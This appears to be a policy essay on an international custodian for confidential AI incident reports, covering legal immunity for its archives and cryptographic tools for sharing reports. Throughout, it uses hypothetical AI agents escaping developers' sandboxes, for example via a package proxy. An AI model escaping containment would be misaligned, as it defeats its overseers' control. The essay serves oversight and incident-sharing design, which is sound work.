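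An American branch would undo much of the benefit of placing the custodian abroad. In the early 1980s, US prosecutors served a grand jury subpoena on the Bank of Nova Scotia's Miami office for records the bank kept in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. The bank objected that local secrecy laws prohibited disclosure. A federal judge fined it $25,000 a day for the delay, for a total of more than $1.8 million. An AI custodian would probably want an office near San Francisco, where several frontier developers are based, and that office would expose it to US subpoenas in the same way.

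In a host agreement, the government of the country where the custodian is based promises to keep its own police and courts out. Swiss law allows such agreements even with some bodies that were not created by treaty. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is a Swiss foundation and got one in 2009. This is probably the most realistic route for a private custodian, but the promise binds only Switzerland.

Under a treaty, every state that joins makes a similar promise. Drafters could adapt existing agreements. UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) notes that governments have often used the United Nations' two conventions on immunity as models when a new intergovernmental organization sets up its headquarters.

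| Threat to the archive | Charity abroad | Body with a host agreement | Organization with treaty immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by the host's police | Possible under ordinary law | Barred | Barred |
| Request for help from the developer's home state to the host | Host's courts can enforce it | Barred | Barred |
| Order to the custodian's branch in the developer's home state | Possible | Possible, unless that state has made its own promise | Barred if that state has joined the treaty |
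| Order to the developer for its own copy | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Hacking | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### What "inviolable" means

The main model is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1950). Section 2 gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives it. Section 3 protects its premises and property from search and seizure. Section 4 makes its archives, and all documents "belonging to it or held by it", inviolable wherever they are.

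"Inviolable" means that a state may not search the archive, seize files from it or order the organization to produce them. The words "held by it" extend this protection to documents that somebody else wrote, which matters a great deal for a custodian. If an AI custodian had the same protection, Company A's report on its escaped agent would be covered once the custodian received it, even if the report was stored on a server in a third country.

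The protection does not cover every copy. When creditors sued over the collapse of the International Tin Council in the 1980s, Britain's highest court held that documents authorized staff had given to outsiders were no longer part of the council's protected archives. If the custodian sent Company B a detailed warning, a court could therefore order Company B to produce it. A leak can have a similar effect. In 2018 Britain's Supreme Court allowed lawyers to use an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks had published, although diplomatic archives are also inviolable.

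An immune organization can still choose to help investigators, and the 1946 convention requires the UN to cooperate with national authorities in the administration of justice. Immunity would let the custodian decide what to release, so its rules for releasing data would matter more.

### *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*

The United States joined the 1946 convention in 1970, but many other international organizations rely on a US law, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which gives them the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them over commercial activities.

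The U.S. Supreme Court decided which standard applies in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private businesses, had helped finance a power plant in India, and local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington over pollution. Chief Justice Roberts held that international organizations get only the immunity that foreign governments have today. The vote was 7–1, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*. Perkins and Pei (2019), in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, write that the decision reversed decades of precedent.

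An AI custodian that charged for membership and promised warnings in return might be engaged in commercial activity, so a member could perhaps sue it in an American court for failing to warn. The decision interpreted only the provision on lawsuits. A separate provision of the same act makes organizations' archives inviolable, so a plaintiff might be able to sue the custodian but not obtain its files. The Court also left room for a founding treaty to grant broader immunity, as the 1946 convention does for the UN. The Indian plaintiffs later lost because lower courts found that their case was based on conduct in India.

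The bigger concern for a custodian is that the president decides by executive order which organizations the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 covers, and can later limit or withdraw the benefits. A custodian that moved abroad to be independent of the American government would still depend on that government's goodwill for its immunity in American courts.

### The Red Cross committee

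The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the best evidence that a private body can get this kind of protection. It is an association under Swiss law, but states have given it tasks in the Geneva Conventions, such as visiting prisoners of war. Its delegates see things in prisons that prosecutors would want to know about, and governments admit them on the understanding that they won't testify.

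The case against Blagoje Simić and others at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tested that understanding. Prosecutors wanted to call a former ICRC interpreter to describe what he had learned through his work. In 1999 the judges ruled that he could not testify. They reasoned that the ICRC needs confidentiality to do its job, and that states had accepted this by joining the Geneva Conventions and by their practice since. Judge David Hunt agreed with the result but thought a court should weigh the ICRC's interest against the need for the evidence.

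The International Criminal Court's rules treat what the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) learns in its work as privileged, so the court can't make present or former ICRC staff testify about it. If the judges think certain information is very important, they have to consult the ICRC, which can still refuse to provide it. The rule does not stop prosecutors from using the same evidence if they get it independently of the ICRC. Under a similar rule for an AI safety custodian, a court could still require Company A's engineer to answer questions, even though it couldn't require the custodian's analyst to do so.

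For immunity in national courts, the ICRC relies on a headquarters agreement with Switzerland, similar agreements in most countries where it works, and national laws. In 1988 the US Congress allowed the president to extend the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 to the ICRC, and President Reagan did so. An AI custodian could ask for the same extension, which would be much quicker than negotiating a treaty.

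A new AI body would have a weaker case than the ICRC, which had more than a century of work behind it when the tribunal ruled. A government that breaks the ICRC's confidentiality also risks losing access to its own captured soldiers. The AI body would have no such record and nothing comparable to withhold, but it might gain a similar position if governments came to depend on its warnings.

#### The 2022 breach

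None of this protected the ICRC from hackers. In January 2022 it discovered that someone had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, including missing persons and their families, detainees, and people separated from their relatives by war or migration. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had contributed the data. The intruders got in on November 9, 2021, through a known flaw in a password-management product that the ICRC had not patched in time, and they went unnoticed for 70 days.

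Early deletion would have only partly limited the damage. If a custodian of AI safety data received ten reports a month and deleted each after three months, a one-time seizure would yield about 30 reports. An intruder who stayed for 70 days would get those and about 23 more that arrived during that time.

Immunity may make hacking more attractive, because a government that can't lawfully demand a file may decide to steal it. Immunity can also make outside inspection harder. A custodian with immunity should therefore invite independent security testers and publish how quickly it fixes what they find, since no regulator can require it to.

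### Estonia's data embassy

In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement that protects servers rather than an organization. Estonia keeps copies of important records, such as its population and land registers, in a data center in Luxembourg so that the state could keep working if an attack or invasion disabled the originals. Luxembourg promised to treat the server space as inviolable, much like an embassy, and its officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

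The data embassy arrangement shows that a host government will promise to stay out of a particular server room, and that two countries can agree on this without a global treaty. It is a poor fit for a private custodian because the protection belongs to a state. If Canada sponsored a data embassy for AI safety reports, the files would be safer from the host's police, but Canada would control the legal protection and might want to see them. Splitting encrypted files among several countries could make the custodian less dependent on any one of them.

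### How weapons inspectors keep industrial secrets

Two treaty organizations have handled companies' secrets for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants as well as military sites.

The IAEA and the OPCW both try to collect no more than they need. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, as long as they can examine it again later. At the OPCW, the state that supplies information initially classifies it as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". Staff see only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. During an inspection, a plant may cover equipment or turn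 off screens unrelated to the treaty.

An AI custodian could copy most of this. It could leave the full logs with Company A and send an analyst to read them in the company's office, as long as Company A preserved them unchanged.

The OPCW's rules on releasing information are stricter than an AI custodian would want. The OPCW can publish information with the consent of the state it concerns, and general information about how the treaty is working if its governing bodies agree. It may release confidential information only as the treaty requires. These rules suit an inspectorate, whose main job is to judge whether a state has complied. An AI custodian also has to warn Company B, and the warning may come too late if the custodian must first get a government's consent.

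A bigger difference is that both organizations deal mainly with states. An American chemical company sends its declaration to the Commerce Department, and the US government passes the information on to the OPCW. Federal law exempts these declarations from public-records requests but allows officials to share them with congressional committees and law enforcement. Under an AI treaty on this model, a developer's data would pass through its own government on the way to the archive, even though the developer may have wanted a custodian precisely to avoid that government.

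#### Known failures

In 2012 hackers published contact details, taken from an old server, for scores of experts who had worked with the IAEA. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their rented car contained equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The officers had diplomatic passports, so the Dutch expelled them instead of prosecuting them.

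Insiders have also released OPCW documents. An engineering assessment made public in 2019 disagreed with the organization's findings on an attack in Douma, Syria. An inquiry ordered by the director-general concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Their supporters said the organization had suppressed dissent. An AI custodian would face the same problem if its analysts disagreed about how dangerous a model was, and secrecy rules alone would not settle who was right.

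These cases involved personal details and internal disputes more than companies' trade secrets. A company that lost a secret would have limited recourse. The chemical weapons treaty provides for a commission to handle confidentiality disputes, and the director-general can waive a staff member's immunity after a serious breach. But the organization is not liable for breaches by its staff. Developers might reasonably ask an AI custodian for insurance or a compensation fund in exchange for giving up the right to sue.

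### What stays within the home state's reach

Suppose a treaty organization holds Company A's report in its archive, the United States has joined the treaty, and everyone respects it. A federal prosecutor can't get the report from the archive, but can still subpoena Company A for its logs and its copy of the report, and question the engineer. The archive does protect the collection, including other companies' reports and the custodian's analysis.

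That protection matters less if the US government already has its own report. If the White House task force's demand for immediate disclosure becomes an enforceable duty that covers near misses, the government will often receive Company A's report before a foreign archive does.

The home state may also stop the information from leaving. Under American export rules, sending unpublished technical information abroad can require a license, and so can showing it to a foreign employee in the United States. The rules on hacking tools exempt information shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, which would help with Company A's report. A test result that explained how to produce a dangerous pathogen might well need a license. Results about nuclear weapons design would be even harder to send abroad, since the government treats such information as restricted even if a private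 party produced it. If a developer ran its tests with an intelligence agency, the results might be classified from the start.

So the data that most needs protection is the hardest to send abroad. A custodian could keep it in the developer's country and send only general findings to the international archive, but the data would again be exposed to ordinary subpoenas.

#### An interested host

A host government may not be neutral either. Canada, France and Britain all have their own AI companies to promote, and their security services would like to know which models can break into computer networks. A custodian in an EU country would also hold information that the European Commission has sought from companies. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according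 to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A reputation for neutrality is not enough either. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments around the world while American and West German intelligence secretly owned it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993. Many of the company's customers had presumably found its Swiss address reassuring, though it was not a custodian and had no immunity.

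A custodian of AI safety data should choose a host country that has signed a binding agreement before any data arrives, and should be able to move. The agreement could require the host to give a year's notice before withdrawing its protection and to let the custodian take its servers elsewhere in that time. Because a host about to seize the files might ignore the agreement, the custodian should keep its encryption keys in another country.

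### The proposals of autumn 2026

Since the breaches of that summer, several governments have called for international sharing of AI incident reports, but none of the published texts would create a protected archive.

On September 21, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed a statement reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked governments to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Verification would require confidential data, but the statement does not mention archives or immunity. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. The American government was rejecting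 any push to regulate AI at the time, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

The United States did want a narrower arrangement with China, its main rival. It had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press report cited by Davis (2026) in *U.S. and China Discuss AI Incident Alerts Ahead of Trump-xi Talks*. These notifications would pass from one government to the other, so they would not help a developer that wanted to avoid both.

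Singapore's proposal comes closest to a custodian's work. On October 28 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a voluntary pilot in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would report failures and near misses across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Participants would first agree on categories and what details to record, then explore secure ways to collect and exchange reports. Wong wanted users' accounts because most current information comes from developers. The owner of the server in Company A's near miss could report to such a pilot, but only if the owner noticed the agent. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised talks among experts but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

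Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on November 9. They committed to information sharing and early warning, and recognized the value of telling one another about serious incidents and "precursor signals". On a shared institution, they recognized only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also agreed to create a public repository of evaluation results, limited to non-sensitive findings. The French safety group CeSIA said the commitments lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). For a prospective custodian, the declaration at least shows that some frontier developers will discuss an international mechanism.

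Canada wants a permanent body called a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had raised the idea of a safety organization with foreign counterparts by September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he was still urging governments to set one up quickly on December 3. Canada does not appear to have said whether the board would hold confidential reports or have immunity. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney once chaired and which is an association under Swiss law, not a treaty organization. If Canada copied that structure, the new board's archive would need a separate host agreement.

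All these schemes would also depend on what national systems collect. GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require reports. Connecting national systems would not uncover an escape that Company A never reported to anyone.

A faster route would be to give the archive to an organization that already has immunity. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and a reporting framework for AI developers. It discusses the framework's first results in *Inside AI risk management*. In *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, former UN official Gabriel Accascina criticizes SAFE, the industry's draft exchange, for including no international public institution.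 He wants the OECD and UN bodies to help define incidents and spread the lessons, but not to see confidential reports.

That would make SAFE more legitimate, but it would not make its files any safer. To protect the files, the OECD would have to hold them itself, and its member governments would have to agree not to read them. A small pilot modeled on Singapore's approach could test whether they would agree, starting with near-miss reports that contain no export-controlled information.

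## Computing on safety data that the custodian cannot read

Developers would find it easier to believe a promise by OECD governments not to read an archive if the archive's own staff couldn't read it either. A custodian that couldn't read the reports could not leak them, misuse them or surrender them to a court in readable form. It could still be useful, because cryptographic methods can compute some answers from data without revealing it. These methods are good at counting and finding exact matches, but much worse at handling the written accounts from which engineers learn most.

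### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

Suppose three developers had 4, 7 and 2 near misses last month. They want to know the total, but none wants to reveal its own count. With additive secret sharing, each developer splits its count into three random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends one to each of three servers run by separate organizations. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100.

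The developer with four near misses picks two random shares, say 38 and 90. The third must then be 78, because 38 + 90 + 78 = 206, which is 4 more than twice 101. The other developers do the same with their own counts.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with 4 near misses | 38 | 90 | 78 | 4 |
| Developer with 7 | 15 | 61 | 32 | 7 |
| Developer with 2 | 83 | 44 | 77 | 2 |
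| Server's total | 35 | 94 | 86 | **13** |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. Anyone can then add 35, 94 and 86 to get 215, which wraps around to 13.

Servers 1 and 2 could compare the shares 38 and 90 and still learn nothing about the first developer's count, because every count from 0 to 100 fits some third share and all third shares are equally likely.

Secret sharing is one way to do secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) explains informally that such a computation is secure if each party learns nothing beyond its own input and output. More elaborate versions can multiply and compare numbers, so developers could also count how many of them had seen an agent escape by a particular route.

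If the organizations running the three servers all collude, they can reconstruct every count, so they should have different owners and preferably be in different countries. If one server loses its shares, nobody can compute the total. The method also can't detect a false entry. If the developer with seven near misses enters 0, the total comes out as 6 and looks normal.

Even an accurate total can reveal too much in a small group. Suppose three developers had four, seven and two near misses, and each learns only that the total is 13. The first can work out that the other two had nine between them. If the first and second share their counts, they can work out that the third had two. In a group of six, five members would have to collude to learn the sixth's exact count, but a total of zero would still reveal that every member had none.

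### The Boston wage-gap study

Boston employers have used secure multi-party computation for about a decade to measure how much less they pay women than men. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the mayor's office, asks employers to sign a pledge and submit payroll data every two years. *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (Boston University, 2023) reports that the university's software divides each employer's data into pieces and masks them with random numbers. The council gets combined figures without seeing any company's payroll.

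The Boston Women's Workforce Council's 2016 report covered 69 companies and 112,600 employees, and its 2021 report covered 134 companies and 156,000 employees (the council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*). The employees in the 2021 report made up 14% of the Greater Boston workforce (Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*). Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gender wage gap fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. Changes in which employers took part could explain some of that fall.

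In May 2025 the university launched a statewide version. According to Boston University's *From Data to Policy*, it now supports a law requiring Massachusetts companies above a certain size to submit payroll data every year. So the method can work with mandatory reporting as well as voluntary pledges.

An AI custodian could use the same approach to compute near misses per thousand hours of agent testing. But developers have no shared definition of a near miss, whereas employers already keep payroll records and largely agree on what a salary is. An average over six developers would also reveal more about each of them than an average over 134 companies, which reveals very little about any one company.

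### Keys divided among several holders

Company B can't work out what to fix from a total of 13 near misses, so someone will sometimes need to read a full report. Threshold decryption lets a custodian store the report so that a set number of keyholders must act together to open it.

*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) explains the simplest way to split a key. Each holder gets one point on a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret key. Countless lines pass through any one point, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. If the key is 42 and the line rises by 17 at each step, three holders get the points (1, 59), (2, 76) and (3, 93). The holders of the first and third points can see that the line rises by 34 over two steps, or 17 per step, so they subtract 17 from 59 and get 42. A real system works modulo a very large prime number, so that a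 single point reveals nothing about the key. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of holders needed to three or more.

In full threshold decryption, each holder uses its share to do part of the decryption, and the complete key never exists in one place.

A custodian could seal Company A's logs so that any three of five holders could together open them in an emergency. If each holder had an independent 10% chance of being hacked or pressured into helping open the logs, the chance of this happening to at least three would be under 1%. If each instead had an independent 10% chance of being unreachable, enough holders would be available to open the logs 99% of the time.

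The main weakness is that holders may not be independent. Five organizations that use the same cloud company could all lose their shares to one intruder, and five in the same country could all receive an order from the same court. The mathematics also doesn't prevent three holders from agreeing to open a file without a good reason.

### Sealed processors

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a computer's hardware. It keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read the data. It also issues a signed certificate showing which program ran. Enclaves can run ordinary software, including AI models, at close to normal speed.

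OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested enclaves in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Evaluators often don't want a developer to see their test questions, and the developer doesn't want to hand over its model. The partners used harmless stand-ins: GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the process:

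1. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data.
2. Both organizations inspected the code and signed their approval.
3. The real model and data went into the enclave through encrypted channels.
4. The enclave ran the approved code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The exercise took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files and run the test. Most of the rest was spent agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) concludes that the exercise showed a government body and an AI company could negotiate and enforce shared control of an evaluation. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture from the researcher, but a developer would probably want it hidden for an unreleased model.

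In August 2026, the AI auditing organization AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute used OpenMined's software to test Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, add that Google had previously relied on contracts and on promises not to log test prompts.

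The enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware and its certificates to keep Google out. The test also used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A full test of a frontier system would need many linked processors, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those processors could leak information about the model.

OpenMined also lists pilots and partnerships with Twitter, Reddit, Meta and Microsoft, but its announcement gives no results from them.

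A custodian of incident data could put six developers' logs into an enclave and run a program that searches for escape routes that appear in more than one developer's logs. The program could release a single sentence that names the route but not the developers.

The main weakness is the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker fits a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. Both work because these enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and fixing this requires changes to the processor itself. Guarded data centers make such attacks harder because the attacker has to reach the machine, but guards offer little protection if the developer fears the data center's owner or the government of the country it is in. Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite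 Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from one line of AMD processors using software alone.

### Proof without the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a color-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He shows them to a woman, puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. She will always be right if she can see the colors, but if she is bluffing, she has to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

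In the secret-sharing example, a custodian could use such proofs to make it harder for developers to lie. Each night, a developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its incident log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. At the end of the month, the developer would prove that the log contained exactly seven entries marked as near misses and that its shares added up to seven.

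The proof shows only that the count matches the log, so it would still succeed if the engineers never recorded an eighth escape. Zero-knowledge proofs also require a lot of computing power for large computations, though counting log entries is a small one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) mentions research on a different use, protecting a model's weights while the model is running.

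### Adding noise to the answer

Secret sharing hides what each developer puts in, but the exact total still comes out. Differential privacy adds random noise to the published answer, so that nobody can be sure whether any one developer's data affected it. A method M has this property at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one developer's record, and for any set of results S,

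Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more protection. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that Company A had an escape this quarter. The published answer can raise that estimate to at most 73% if ε = 1, and to at most 52.5% if ε = 0.1.

Suppose a custodian wants to publish how many of six developers had an escape. One developer can change the count by at most 1, so the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a true count of 3 might be published as 1.6 or 4.4. At ε = 0.1, it is about 14, so the published count might be −9 or 17, which is useless when the true count must be between 0 and 6. The same noise would hardly matter in a survey of 6,000 companies.

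Counting escapes instead of developers makes the problem worse. If one developer could report up to ten escapes, the noise would have to be ten times as large to give the same protection. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Twelve monthly figures at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 12 for the year, which is almost useless.

#### Hiding what prompted an audit

A custodian's actions can expose a source even if its files stay secret. If an engineer reports an escape and an auditor arrives the next week, her managers may guess that she reported it. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study how an auditor could choose its targets partly at random, so that a company can't tell whether a report prompted the visit.

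In the simplest method, the auditor sometimes ignores the reports and picks a developer at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this can do little better than purely random selection. Its advantage is at most δ, the most that one report may change the probability of any pattern of audits. With six developers, random selection misses the most-reported one 83% of the time. With δ = 0.1, the simple method would still miss it at least 73% of the time.

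Their own method adds noise to each company's running count of reports and audits the company with the highest noisy count. Its accuracy improves as the gap between one company's count and the others' grows. They tested it only in simulations because they could not get data from real audits.

Their formulas suggest that the method would work poorly for a typical AI near miss. Suppose an auditor chooses once between two developers at δ = 0.1, a setting that raises a company's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists by at most five percentage points. If one developer has one more report than the other, the method picks it 57% of the time. Reaching 96% requires a lead of ten reports, but only a handful of engineers may have seen the escape.

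### Reports that stay sealed until they match

In an escrow, a third party holds something until agreed conditions are met. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes using one for accusations. A victim of sexual harassment would deposit a complaint with an agent, who would forward it to the authorities only after receiving a second complaint about the same person. Psst.org applies the same idea when it matches workers' concerns.

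The escrow reduces what Ayres and Unkovic call the first-mover disadvantage, in which the first person to accuse someone powerful usually faces the denial and retaliation alone. It also makes matching accusations more credible, because whoever deposits the second complaint doesn't know the first exists and so can't be copying it.

As at Psst.org, some complaints would never match another, and people who would otherwise have gone to the authorities might wait forever. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors proceed with their complaints alone at any time. They think escrows are most useful where people with truthful complaints rarely report them and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing.

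#### Callisto

Callisto, an American nonprofit, runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault at colleges. Its 2018 design lets software find matches without giving Callisto's staff the ability to read any report. As Rajan and colleagues describe it, a report goes through these steps:

1. A survivor enters an unambiguous identifier for the attacker, such as an email address, a phone number or a social media page, and describes what happened.
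2. Her computer and Callisto's key servers together turn the identifier into a long random-looking code. The servers don't learn the identifier, but the same identifier always produces the same code.
3. Her computer derives a straight line from the code, like the one used to split a key, and takes one point on it. The line crosses the vertical axis at a key that protects her report.
4. She sends the encrypted report, the point and a matching tag to a database. The point is locked so that only a lawyer can open it.
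5. If another survivor names the same attacker, the two tags match. The lawyers now have two points on the same line, so they can find the key and read both reports.

A survivor who reports the same attacker twice produces the same point twice, so she can't trigger a match by herself. Callisto splits the secret used to generate the codes between two servers with different administrators. If Callisto lost that secret, new reports could never match old ones.

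Callisto also planned for subpoenas. If any employee had the key to a report, Callisto would have to make that employee decrypt it when subpoenaed, so no employee has the key. The lawyers who can read matched reports work outside Callisto, and attorney-client privilege should protect what they see.

An earlier version, which required users to trust a single organization, ran at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports that survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who didn't. The average delay before reporting an assault fell from 11 months to 4. People who visit such a site may already be more inclined to report, so the escrow probably didn't cause the whole difference.

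Arrieta and Crivellini Eger write in a 2026 article on Callisto's organization that Callisto had difficulty expanding because universities put their own reputations ahead of helping survivors. In October 2023 Callisto opened its service directly to anyone with an American college email address. Callisto reports that survivors in 49 states have since created accounts and that some matches have involved three or more survivors of the same attacker. An escrow for AI employees would likewise do better if it did not depend on developers to host it.

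People have also misused Callisto. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that attackers often enter their own social media details, so after a match the lawyers first check that each report is genuine. People have also uploaded terabytes of data to run up Callisto's costs, so it doesn't accept attachments.

An AI escrow would also be more vulnerable to guessing, because there are so few developers to name. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with the secret behind the codes could try every possible name and find out whom each report concerns. The thief would have to try thousands of names for a college but only six for frontier AI companies. Naming the particular test as well as the company would help, provided that both engineers used exactly the same name for the test.

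#### Later designs

Arun and colleagues would divide the escrow among several organizations, so that nobody could open a report early without a majority of them. Each person would also choose how large a group of matching reports hers must belong to before the escrow revealed it. An engineer accusing her employer might reasonably want a larger group than a student accusing a classmate. If three people asked for groups of two, three and five, all three reports would stay sealed. If a fourth person then asked for a group of three, the escrow would release every report except the one from the person who asked for five.

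Arun and colleagues also want the escrow to reveal everyone's real identity after a match, to deter people from filing false reports to learn what others have said. Users would have to register in advance, ideally when they started work, so that registering would not arouse suspicion. Rajan and colleagues object that whoever handled registration would know who was likely to be using the service. They also doubt that people trust a group of organizations as easily as a single one they can hold responsible. *Cryptography for #MeToo* describes another design, WhoToo, which also keeps the accused person's name confidential and makes false accusations traceable.

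*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) analyzes a related idea for public statements, a letter whose signatures stay secret until enough people have signed. Some of the anonymous signatories of the Right to Warn letter might have given their names if 50 others had done so at the same time. Cashman warns that the organizer could be collecting names to leak them, and that people might sign in bad faith and withdraw as soon as the letter appeared. If 50 real supporters were enough for safety and up to five signers might withdraw, the organizer should wait for 55 signatures.

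### Written reports

No working system appears to use these methods on AI incident reports. In July 2026, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed privacy-preserving incident sharing as a suggested project. The nearest examples are the double-blind evaluations, which test a model with a fixed set of prompts and don't require interpreting what happened in an accident.

Incident reports are hard to compute on because the important parts are in ordinary prose. One engineer might write that an agent "got out through the package proxy" and another that a model "reached the internet via our dependency mirror". A person who knew the systems would see that these could be the same flaw. A matching system like Callisto's would treat them as unrelated, because changing a single character produces a different code. Callisto avoids the problem by matching on an attacker's identifier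 and leaving the survivor's account for the lawyer to read.

Developers could fill in a form with fixed categories, such as the type of tool the agent used and whether it reached an outside system. Secure computation could then count and compare the answers. But someone has to write the categories beforehand, and a new kind of escape would fall under "other", where it would be easy to miss. NASA's analysts telephone pilots to clear up confusing points in their reports, but a custodian that can't read the reports wouldn't know what to ask.

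A language model in an enclave could compare the written accounts and release only a short warning. This is probably the most promising approach, since enclaves can already run such models. But the model could miss a connection or invent one, and no human could check its reasoning without reading the reports. Its warning might also include a detail that identifies the developer. The custodian could measure how often the model makes each of these mistakes by testing it on fictional reports before using it on real ones.

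Requiring a match is also a problem when the purpose is to prevent accidents, because Company A's report would stay sealed until Company B's own agent had escaped in the same way. Under such a rule, United's 1974 warning would have stayed sealed until TWA Flight 514 crashed.

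## Rules that oblige a custodian to alert the government

If a single report shows that people are in danger, a custodian can't wait for a matching one. It needs an escalation rule, which says when it must or may pass information to a government. A complete rule settles seven things:

- the trigger, meaning the kind of event that counts
- who decides whether an event meets the trigger
- the deadline, and when the clock starts
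- who receives the alert
- what the alert contains
- whether the source of the report learns of it
- who checks the decision afterward

Accidents and crimes trigger an alert under NASA's aviation reporting system, a simple rule that pilots know before they file. A rule for AI is harder to write. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in June 2026 that even for ordinary cyberattacks, the United States had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring reports.

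### Must, may, or only with consent

Under a consent rule, the custodian may alert the government only if the source of the data agrees. FS-ISAC, the banks' information-sharing center, works this way with governments, and most developers would probably prefer it. The rule fails when a developer wants to hide something, such as a model's escape, because the developer won't agree to an alert.

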